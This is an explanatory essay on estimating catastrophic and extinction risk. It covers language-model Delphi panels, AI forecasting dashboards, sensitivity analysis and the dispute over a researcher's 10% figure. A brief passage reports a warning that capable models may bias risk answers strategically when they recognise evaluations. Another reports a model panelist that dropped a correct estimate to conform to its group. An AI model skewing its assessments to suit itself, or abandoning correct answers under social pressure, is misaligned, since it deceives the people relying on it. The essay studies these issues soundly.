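A detailed risk model may need hundreds of inputs, far more than a panel of specialists can work through. A 1990 assessment of five American nuclear power plants took several hundred experts and several years. Even a three-round Delphi study usually lasts three or four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. The evidence may change soon after the panel finishes, and organisers can rarely afford to reconvene it. Some analysts have therefore begun to ask large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, which can answer in minutes.

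### A Delphi panel of language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced everyone in a Delphi study with a language model, including the facilitator. Their full procedure has five steps:

1. The analyst writes a briefing that defines the quantity and sets out the evidence and assumptions.
2. Five copies of a model each receive a different persona. For questions about hacking, these include a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons without seeing the other answers.
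3. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without linking any view to a persona.
4. Each panelist reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The analyst takes the mean or median of the final answers.

The first test used quantities with known answers, the success rates of AI systems on three published hacking benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time and had a panel estimate it in a single round from the other results and a description of each system. The two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing the average of the other systems' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models' estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates.

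The models did more than recall published scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the scores on one benchmark without supplying the other results, the errors were about three to four times as large. The models also depended on the evidence in the briefing. On two of the benchmarks, hiding the systems' names and descriptions turned correlations above 0.9 negative.

This is good evidence that models can estimate a missing value in a table, but existential risk requires estimates far outside the data in any table. On one benchmark, the panel made its largest errors when the hidden system had outperformed all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

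### Comparing the models with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, Malcolm Murray and colleagues had asked two panels how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

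The second study, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, was about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The models' probability estimates mostly agreed with the experts', but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attacks did not. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI system the panels considered.

| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
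|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making attacks | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Total attempts (the product) | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

A modeller who used Claude Opus 4.1 for both inputs would estimate about 19 times as many attacks as one who used GPT-5.1. Reading the models' reasons would not settle which to trust, because both listed much the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different numbers.

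The third study tested whether the method would work in another field. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues had asked 22 specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz gave the models new personas, such as a glacier specialist and an ice-sheet modeller. With strong warming, both models gave a median rise of about 65 mm by 2050, roughly half the experts' 120 mm. For 2300 the two models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The 2019 study may have been in the models' training data, so any agreement with the experts is weaker evidence than in the hacking studies.

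Lorenz and Fritz also added measurements from after 2018 to the briefing and ran the GPT-5.1 panel again. The new data showed that ice loss had stayed close to its earlier trend, and the panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A drop is reasonable, but nobody can yet check whether it was the right size. The original GPT-5.1 run on ice sheets cost $17 and took 24 minutes, so an analyst could repeat it whenever new measurements came out.

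### Weekly forecasts of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts by AI models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard shows each model's answers and their unweighted median.

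The main questions use the institute's usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, with deadlines from six months ahead to 2100. Other questions cover the loss of human control to AI, human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks, and harm from AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Some of these have much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

The table compares the models' first published medians, from 10 September, with those of the experts on the institute's LEAP panel, who answered similar questions in May and June.

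| Global catastrophe | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models gave higher figures than the experts in every row, and the gap was widest for AI by 2050. The models' medians imply a yearly risk from AI of about 0.29% between 2031 and 2050 and 0.14% for the rest of the century. The experts' medians imply 0.09% and 0.06% for the same periods. The models' figures therefore also put more of the risk in the 2030s and 2040s. The models differed from one another too. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

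AIRO also measures how the risk forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have on the Epoch index in six months. It then forecasts the risks again, assuming that the score is higher or lower than its median forecast. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the 0.47% forecast to about 0.67%.

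### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI models are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. By July 2026 that lead had probably gone, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

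Metaculus holds a separate contest between people and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open contest on the same site in August 2026.

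Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, disputes the ForecastBench result. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares new models with human forecasts collected in 2024, and that the models rely on market prices. Epoch AI explains that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. On the market questions, forecasters receive the current price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, although the superforecasters' median and one AI system came close. Parity between models and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean only that both are good at staying close to the market price.

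The Metaculus result is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that AI models are calibrated on unprecedented catastrophes. Human extinction has no market price or series of past cases, and checking very small probabilities takes hundreds or thousands of outcomes. AIRO's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe within 12 months was 0.01%. If the true risk were 1%, a hundred times higher, there would still be a 99% chance that the year passed without one. Repeating the forecast every week doesn't help much, because 52 forecasts of the same event are not 52 separate tests. AIRO's questions about smaller disasters are more useful, since some may happen soon enough to show whether its probabilities are too high or too low.

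### Copied figures

ForecastBench supplies a market price. The nearest equivalent for extinction is a published survey, which a model may simply repeat. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) tested how much models agree. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models one of the extinction questions from Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers.

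| | AI models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number asked | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Answers from models built by 33 developers varied far less than the researchers' answers did. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what such sources say. The similarity of the answers is therefore poor evidence that 10% is right. Ord's figure for AI is also 10%, as is the median from another version of the question in Grace's survey, so a model could have learned the number from several sources.

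Copying one survey can't fully explain the models' answers, since their median was twice the researchers' median on the same question. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, also gave higher answers. In Kauk's statistical model, a typical answer is 7.0% for the cheapest models and 13.2% for those near the top of the price range. The expensive models may have reasoned better, or their developers may have trained them on different material. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates change when developers leave published figures out of the training data. AIRO's models search the web, which creates a related problem. Unless the organisers block the relevant pages, a model could read the expert surveys, or AIRO's own forecast from the week before, and treat the figure as new evidence.

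An analyst who averages a survey of experts with a panel of models whose training data includes the survey may be counting the same opinions twice. Asking the models about a quantity that no survey has covered, such as one step in a new chain of events, makes it harder for them to copy the experts' answers.

### Wording and shared errors

Language models can misread an ambiguous question the same way as one another. In a briefing on ransomware, Barrett and colleagues wrote that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. They then asked for the average ransom. The human experts gave the average among victims who pay. Four of the five panelists on each AI panel began from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims.

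By reading the models' reasoning, Lorenz and Fritz traced the cause to an unclear sentence in the question. When they reworded it to specify victims who pay, the median first answer for the least capable AI system more than tripled, from $180,000 to $575,000 with GPT-5.1 and from $175,000 to $575,000 with Claude Opus 4.1. Kauk used only one English prompt, so we can't tell from that study how much the 10% depends on the prompt's wording. Researchers could easily repeat the 2022 public survey's experiment with models, asking some for a percentage and giving others a list of rare events before asking for odds.

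The discussion between rounds made the misreading worse on one panel. A Claude Opus 4.1 panelist had correctly started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, the panelist cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that its estimate was an outlier and that it should moderate it. The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its answer and pointed out that the others might be mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

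Giving one model several personas adds little independence. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after reading the mediator's summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary. If the errors of five personas had a correlation of 0.9, the panel would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent judges, by the formula in the section on combining answers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by disagreement between different models, because the final spread on a single panel is too narrow.

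Using more models doesn't always improve the result. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus contest trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, compared with 0.26 for the ten best. AIRO avoids this problem by using only four strong models. But at launch all four came from two companies, so they may share training data and methods, and the median can't correct an error that most of them make.

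The same model can answer differently when asked again. Kauk put every question to each model five times. Only 54% of the variation in single answers reflected stable differences between models and their settings, and the rest was variation between runs. Averaging five runs raised the stable share to 85%. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces random noise, but it does not correct a bias that appears in every run.

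### AI judging the risk from AI

AI companies have a conflict of interest when the models they train assess the risk from their own products. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the paper from the 2026 workshop of 22 specialists, calls this problem "epistemic circularity". It warns that as AI systems become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their answers may become biased, possibly for strategic reasons.

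So far there is no sign that models rate the risk from AI lower than experts do. Subtracting AIRO's 6% for AI by 2050 from its 8.5% for all causes leaves 2.5% for everything else, and the same subtraction for the human experts leaves 2.2%. This comparison is rough, because medians do not have to add up, but it suggests that the two sets of estimates differ mainly on AI, with the models giving higher ones. The models could still be biased, since training could have taught them to stress the dangers of AI or to play them down. Where a model's answer about AI would decide the result, an analyst should ask human specialists the same question and report both answers.

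### What the workshop asked for

The workshop participants were interested in using models as experts because so few people understand both AI and a particular hazard. Some worried that the method is new and has little evidence to support it. The workshop paper accepts that models can give coherent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risk, but finds that nobody has shown those estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. It also cites Selby and colleagues, who found that models favoured subjects well covered in their training data and were inconsistent with one another. Much has been written about human extinction, but it has never happened, so training on that text may make a model sound informed without making it accurate.

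The paper recommends testing models on different kinds of risks and scenarios, comparing models first and then prompts and tasks. The small effect of personas in Lorenz and Fritz's study supports that order, although the ransom question shows that unclear wording can matter as much as the choice of model. The paper also suggests adapting benchmarks like ForecastBench to specialised technical questions, which are closer to the inputs a risk model needs than questions about elections or share prices.

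Researchers can check some inputs by experiment. In an uplift study, for example, they give novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task. An analyst could have a panel of models predict the improvement before the results come out, then compare the prediction with the measurement. If the panel does badly, the analyst has a reason to distrust its answers about similar steps that nobody can test.

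In the meantime, the workshop paper recommends using models within structured procedures such as Delphi and combining their estimates with human oversight. This is partly because policymakers may trust a panel of human experts more than a panel of models, even when the models forecast equally well.

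## Using the numbers in a model and reporting them

Whether the judges are people or AI models, some of the inputs they supply could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The model will still produce a precise-looking result. Before publishing that result, the modeller should find out which inputs it depends on and how much each would have to change to alter the decision.

### The break-even probability

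Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a programme that cuts the risk of human extinction by 1% of its value. If the risk is p and 8 billion people are alive, the programme saves 0.01 × p × 8 billion lives on average, or 80 million × p. Each expected life saved therefore costs

$1 billion / (80 million × p) = $12.50 / p

If the government will pay up to $5 million to save a life, the programme passes when p is above the break-even value of $12.50 / $5 million, or 1 in 400,000. At a risk of 0.01%, each expected life saved costs $125,000 and the programme passes easily. At 1 in 15 million, the median answer in the second version of the 2022 public survey, each expected life saved costs $187.5 million and the programme fails.

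Break-even analysis gives the judges an easier question. They no longer have to say what p is, only whether it is above 1 in 400,000. That is slightly less than the lifetime risk of dying from lightning, about 1 in 300,000. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than that should support the programme, provided they accept the other numbers. (The calculation counts only people alive today. Someone who also values future generations would set the break-even risk lower.)

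The 1% is an assumption too, and the result depends on it just as much. If f is the fraction by which the programme cuts the risk, the programme passes when

f × p > $1 billion / (8 billion × $5 million) = 1 in 40 million

If the risk is 0.01%, f must be above 0.025%. The true effect could easily be smaller than 1%, because a programme can also do harm. If it has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 1% and a 45% chance of raising it by 1%, the average cut is only 0.1%.

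The size of a percentage cut in risk also depends on whether it means a share of the existing risk or a number of percentage points. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, argues that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save over eight million expected lives. That is right for a cut of 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 10% and they cut it by 0.1% of its value, to 9.99%, they save about 800,000 expected lives. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is also possible only if the risk is at least that large, which rules it out for a risk of 1 in 15 million.

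### Testing one input, then several

A one-at-a-time sensitivity test moves each input across its plausible range while the others stay at their central values. For the programme, the ranges might be these:

| Input | Central value | Range tested | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 15 million to 1 in 100 | $187.5 million to $1,250 |
| Fraction cut (f) | 1% | 0.01% to 10% | $12.5 million to $12,500 |
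| Cost of the programme | $1 billion | $0.5 billion to $3 billion | $62,500 to $375,000 |

No plausible budget changes the decision, so the modeller can stop refining the budget and work on the other two inputs.

This test can miss combinations. The programme passes if the risk is 1 in 100,000 and f stays at 1%, and it passes if f is 0.1% and the risk stays at 1 in 10,000. Each expected life costs $1.25 million in both cases. If both inputs are at these lower values, it costs $12.5 million and the programme fails. A joint test changes the inputs together:

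| Risk | Cut by 10% | Cut by 1% | Cut by 0.1% | Cut by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $125,000 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million | $125 million |
| 1 in 15 million | $18.75 million | $187.5 million | $1.9 billion | $18.75 billion |

Two officials who agree that the risk is about 1 in 100 do not need to agree on f, because every entry in the top row is below $5 million. The same is true if they agree on 1 in 15 million, because the programme fails at every value of f in the table. Disagreement about f matters only in the rows between.

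### Distributions in place of single numbers

The table doesn't show how likely each combination is, and the modeller may think some are much more likely than others. Giving each input a probability distribution adds that information. For example, the risk might lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, and f between 0.1% and 10%, with every factor of ten within each range equally likely. A computer can then draw a value for each input and calculate the cost, repeating this thousands of times.

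The programme passes in about 65% of the draws, and the median cost is $1.25 million per life saved. But the average risk is about 1 in 9,200 and the average cut is about 2.1%, so the cost per expected life saved is about $54,000. A government that wants to save the most lives on average should use the $54,000 figure and fund the programme, even though it fails in about a third of the draws.

That low figure comes mostly from the top of the range. There is only a one-in-four chance that the risk is above 1 in 10,000, but those values account for 90% of the average. Raising the upper end from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 makes the average eight times as high. Lowering the bottom end a hundredfold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, reduces the average by only a third. The modeller should therefore be most careful in choosing the highest value that still seems plausible, and should report how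 changing it affects the result.

The average risk also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If every value of p between the same two endpoints were equally likely, instead of every factor of ten, the average risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

So far the computer has drawn the two inputs independently. They may be linked, since a danger that is hard to control is likely to be both larger and harder to reduce. In the extreme case, where a higher risk always comes with a smaller cut, the cost per expected life rises from $54,000 to about $580,000. The programme still passes, but ignoring a link this strong would overstate its value more than tenfold.

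Analysts can also use the spread to estimate what research might be worth. If a study could reveal the true values of p and f before the government committed the money, the government could cancel the programme in the 35% of cases where it fails. With the independent draws and a life valued at $5 million, that option is worth about $250 million. No real study could reveal so much about extinction, but one that tested the programme's effect on a small scale might be worth a fraction of that sum.

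### Errors in the model itself

These tests vary the inputs and take the formula for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered what happens when the argument behind a very low probability may be wrong. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

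P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for a judge whose reasoning may contain a mistake. A published safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw adds 1 in a million to the total risk, while the case where the argument is sound adds only about 1 in a billion, so the possible flaw accounts for 99.9% of the total. If a recalculation lowered the report's figure to 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change. If an independent check reduced the chance of a flaw to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall to about 1 in 10 million.

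A second safety argument can help even more. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million. But two arguments often rest on the same theory. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shared theory is wrong, the second argument helps no more than the independent check.

Ord and colleagues distinguished between mistakes in a theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. In one of their examples, the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, American scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. The retraction rate is a lower limit on the error rate, since many errors go unnoticed.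 No comparable record exists for P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is wrong, so that number is a guess.

Models of AI risk are especially likely to be incomplete. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the standard methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering assume that analysts can list most of the ways a system could fail. AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error, so a model may leave out the most important type of failure.

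Allowing for model error can reverse a decision, but the modeller must then check which risks the programme would reduce. Suppose the model puts the risk at 1 in 15 million, there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, and if the programme prevented 1% of it, the programme would pass at about $1.2 million per life. However, officials designed the programme around the dangers in the model. If it does nothing about dangers the model missed, it prevents only 1% of a risk of about 1 in 15 million, and still fails. Money for research into unknown dangers might do better.

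Allowing for model error can raise a tiny probability a thousandfold, but it changes high estimates much less. If a chain of steps gives a 10% risk, and there is a 30% chance that the chain is badly wrong, in which case the true risk is 1%, the overall estimate is 7.3%, about a quarter lower.

### Interval probabilities

A modeller who feels unable to defend any distribution can use an interval probability, which gives a lower and an upper limit without specifying which values between them are more likely. This also avoids a problem that Kutej and Rass (2026) describe in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*. They complain that many risk assessments reduce uncertainty to a single probability, which hides the range of possible values and the assumptions.

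An interval is enough when all of it lies on one side of the break-even value. If the risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the $1 billion programme passes at both ends, so there is no need to choose a single number. If the risk is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, the cost per expected life ranges from $12,500 to $125 million. A cautious treasury might then reject the programme because it fails at the lower limit, while a cautious safety agency might fund it because it passes at the upper one. The distribution over the same range gave a definite answer only because it included an extra assumption.

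Intervals also become very wide when a model combines them. If a judge gives each of six steps in a chain a probability between 40% and 80%, the product lies between 0.4% and 26%. New evidence may not narrow an interval. If evidence multiplies the odds by ten, an interval of 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and its ends are still a factor of about 10,000 apart.

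The limits of a range are often guesses themselves. Kutej and Rass use "ignorance" only for cases where people don't know the possible outcomes or mechanisms, and so can't sensibly give even a range. A modeller in that position can honestly write "0 to 100%", but that doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

### The case for giving no number

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the collider argument. A conference speaker had estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety papers contained an error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if they did. Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong and that this was a reason for concern, but complained that the speaker had turned vague feelings into numbers, which then seemed more authoritative than they were.

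Yudkowsky wanted people to discuss instead whether society should adopt a general rule banning every physics experiment whose safety argument is not absolutely certain. That question makes people think of other experiments and what society would lose by banning them. It also avoids suggesting that one new paper with a slightly different probability should change the decision. But a rule of this kind does not help a government choose between two programmes when it can afford only one.

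In a later thread, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky criticised people who exchange probabilities of doom as a mark of identity. He objected that the risk depends on what people do, and that two people with the same number may hold very different views. He would rather ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. A model can meet the first objection by using one probability with the policy and another without it, which it needs anyway to calculate the policy's benefit. The second objection is stronger, because someone who expects a secret laboratory accident and someone who expects an arms race could both say 20%, even though the two risks call for different policies.

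A commenter on the thread said that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should have models that yield rough probabilities. The commenter constantly considers how the risk would change if, for example, a leading company had a three-year head start. These conditional probabilities are more useful than one overall figure because they show which circumstances to try to bring about.

An accurate number can also be an estimate of the wrong quantity. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had given little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast of total demand would not have been enough for them to decide what to build.

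In Scientific American, a member of a team at the research organisation RAND explains that the team doubted whether forecasts of human extinction from AI help policymakers. They therefore studied whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. Such work can show which defences matter without anyone stating a probability. But to decide how much to spend on those defences, a government still needs some idea of how likely an attempt is.

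As a compromise, officials can publish a break-even value, the probability at which their decision would change, and invite people to argue about whether the risk is above or below it. Nobody has to defend a single figure, but the assumptions are open to challenge.

### The dispute over Evan Hubinger's figure

In September 2026 the objection to invented numbers reached a very large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was right about this belief and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both posts. Hubinger considered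 the risk from existing models low but was worried about more capable ones. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people pursues the goals people intend.

Hubinger's statement gave a minimum of 10% and a deadline of about September 2036, but several writers changed one or both. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) kept both. The headline of Maxwell's article kept the ten years but changed "more than 10%" to "10%". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed both the probability and the date.

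The writers who gave 2030 as the date for Hubinger's estimate probably confused "the next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) uses the date for Coxon's claim, where it fits. For Hubinger's estimate, the date makes a large difference, because a constant risk that adds up to 10% over ten years gives only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may not expect a constant risk, so nobody can work out a figure for 2030 from the post.

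The critics objected more to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists discussing COVID-19 could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold added that Hubinger had graduated only in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon had broad experience of how complex systems fail. Gold did not object to public warnings, but wanted people to explain what could go wrong and leave out the probability. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", based on Hubinger's reputation rather than data.

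Gold also recommended Cantrill's *The contagion of fear* (2026) as a response to technologists who spread alarm. Cantrill recalls that when he was a first-year computing student, he and some friends told a crowded computer room that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran, and the students could not undo the panic. The story is a fair warning about how people react to apparent experts. But the students knew there was no virus, while Hubinger was stating a sincere belief. Keeping quiet about a danger one believes in can also do harm.

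The critics are right that the figure is a guess in the sense defined earlier, and that many readers will have taken it for more. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that such figures aren't backed by a track record, which is what makes a superforecaster's number informative. Hubinger's age is a weaker objection, since a researcher with forty years' experience would have no record of predicting extinctions either. Senior researchers also disagree about the risk. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, considers it much lower than the risk of a nuclear holocaust.

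Some well-known researchers supported the warning more clearly than the number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hinton had given CNN a range of 10% to 20% in August and described such figures as gut feeling.

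Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) partly defends the figure on the grounds that "10%" can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane or a drug. This explains the misunderstanding but does little to justify the figure. If "10%" only means "we have no idea, and it could be very bad", nobody should put it in a model as a probability.

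*In partial defence of p(doom)*, an older forum post, offers a better defence. It argues that stating a probability prompts people to ask "why?" and leads them to the arguments. Without a number, Hubinger's first sentence, that AI could kill all humans, would have been compatible with a risk of one in a million. The number showed how seriously he took the danger and gave Gold and Shendruk something definite to dispute. Hubinger could have met much of their criticism by adding that the figure was a personal guess and explaining what led to it and what would change it.

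### A record for each input

A modeller can keep this information with a number by filling in a short record before using the number. The table shows these records for Hubinger's figure, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast for 2050, and the assumed effect of the $1 billion programme.

| Field | Hubinger's figure | Expert panel's forecast | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | More than 10% | 2% | 1% of the risk |
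| Label | Guess | Median of many guesses | Working assumption |
| Source | Evan Hubinger, on X | Median expert on the panel | The modeller |
| Date | 9 September 2026 | May and June 2026 | Date of the model |
| Question wording | None: he volunteered that AI could kill all humans "within the next decade" | In short, how likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050? | None |
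| Range | No upper limit given | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid | 0.01% to 10% |
| What would change it | Not stated, but perhaps a convincing plan for aligning superintelligence | The speed of AI progress up to 2030 | Results from similar programmes |

The wording field should hold the full question with its definitions, because a paraphrase can change the event or the date, as happened with Hubinger's post. The date of the forecast matters most for AI, where forecasts can be outdated within months. If the source gives no range, the modeller should say so in the record and choose a range for the sensitivity tests, labelled as the modeller's own.

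The first two figures describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would be a mistake. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, so a modeller who wants to use his view would first have to ask him for a best guess.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a related framework, by Wisakanto and colleagues, for whole assessments. Assessors put each AI risk in a band instead of giving an exact probability, and record their assumptions and uncertainties as they go. Bands discourage false precision, but they can be too wide to support a decision. A band from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 would contain the programme's break-even risk of 1 in 400,000, so the government would still need to know whether the risk was above or below that value.

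A published result should state the conclusion together with the condition it depends on. "The programme saves lives at $125,000 each" leaves out two uncertain inputs. It is more informative to write, "The programme costs less than $5 million per expected life saved if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 40 million. We assumed that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and that the programme cuts it by 1%, and neither figure comes from data." A reader who disagrees with either assumption can then replace it and see whether the decision changes.
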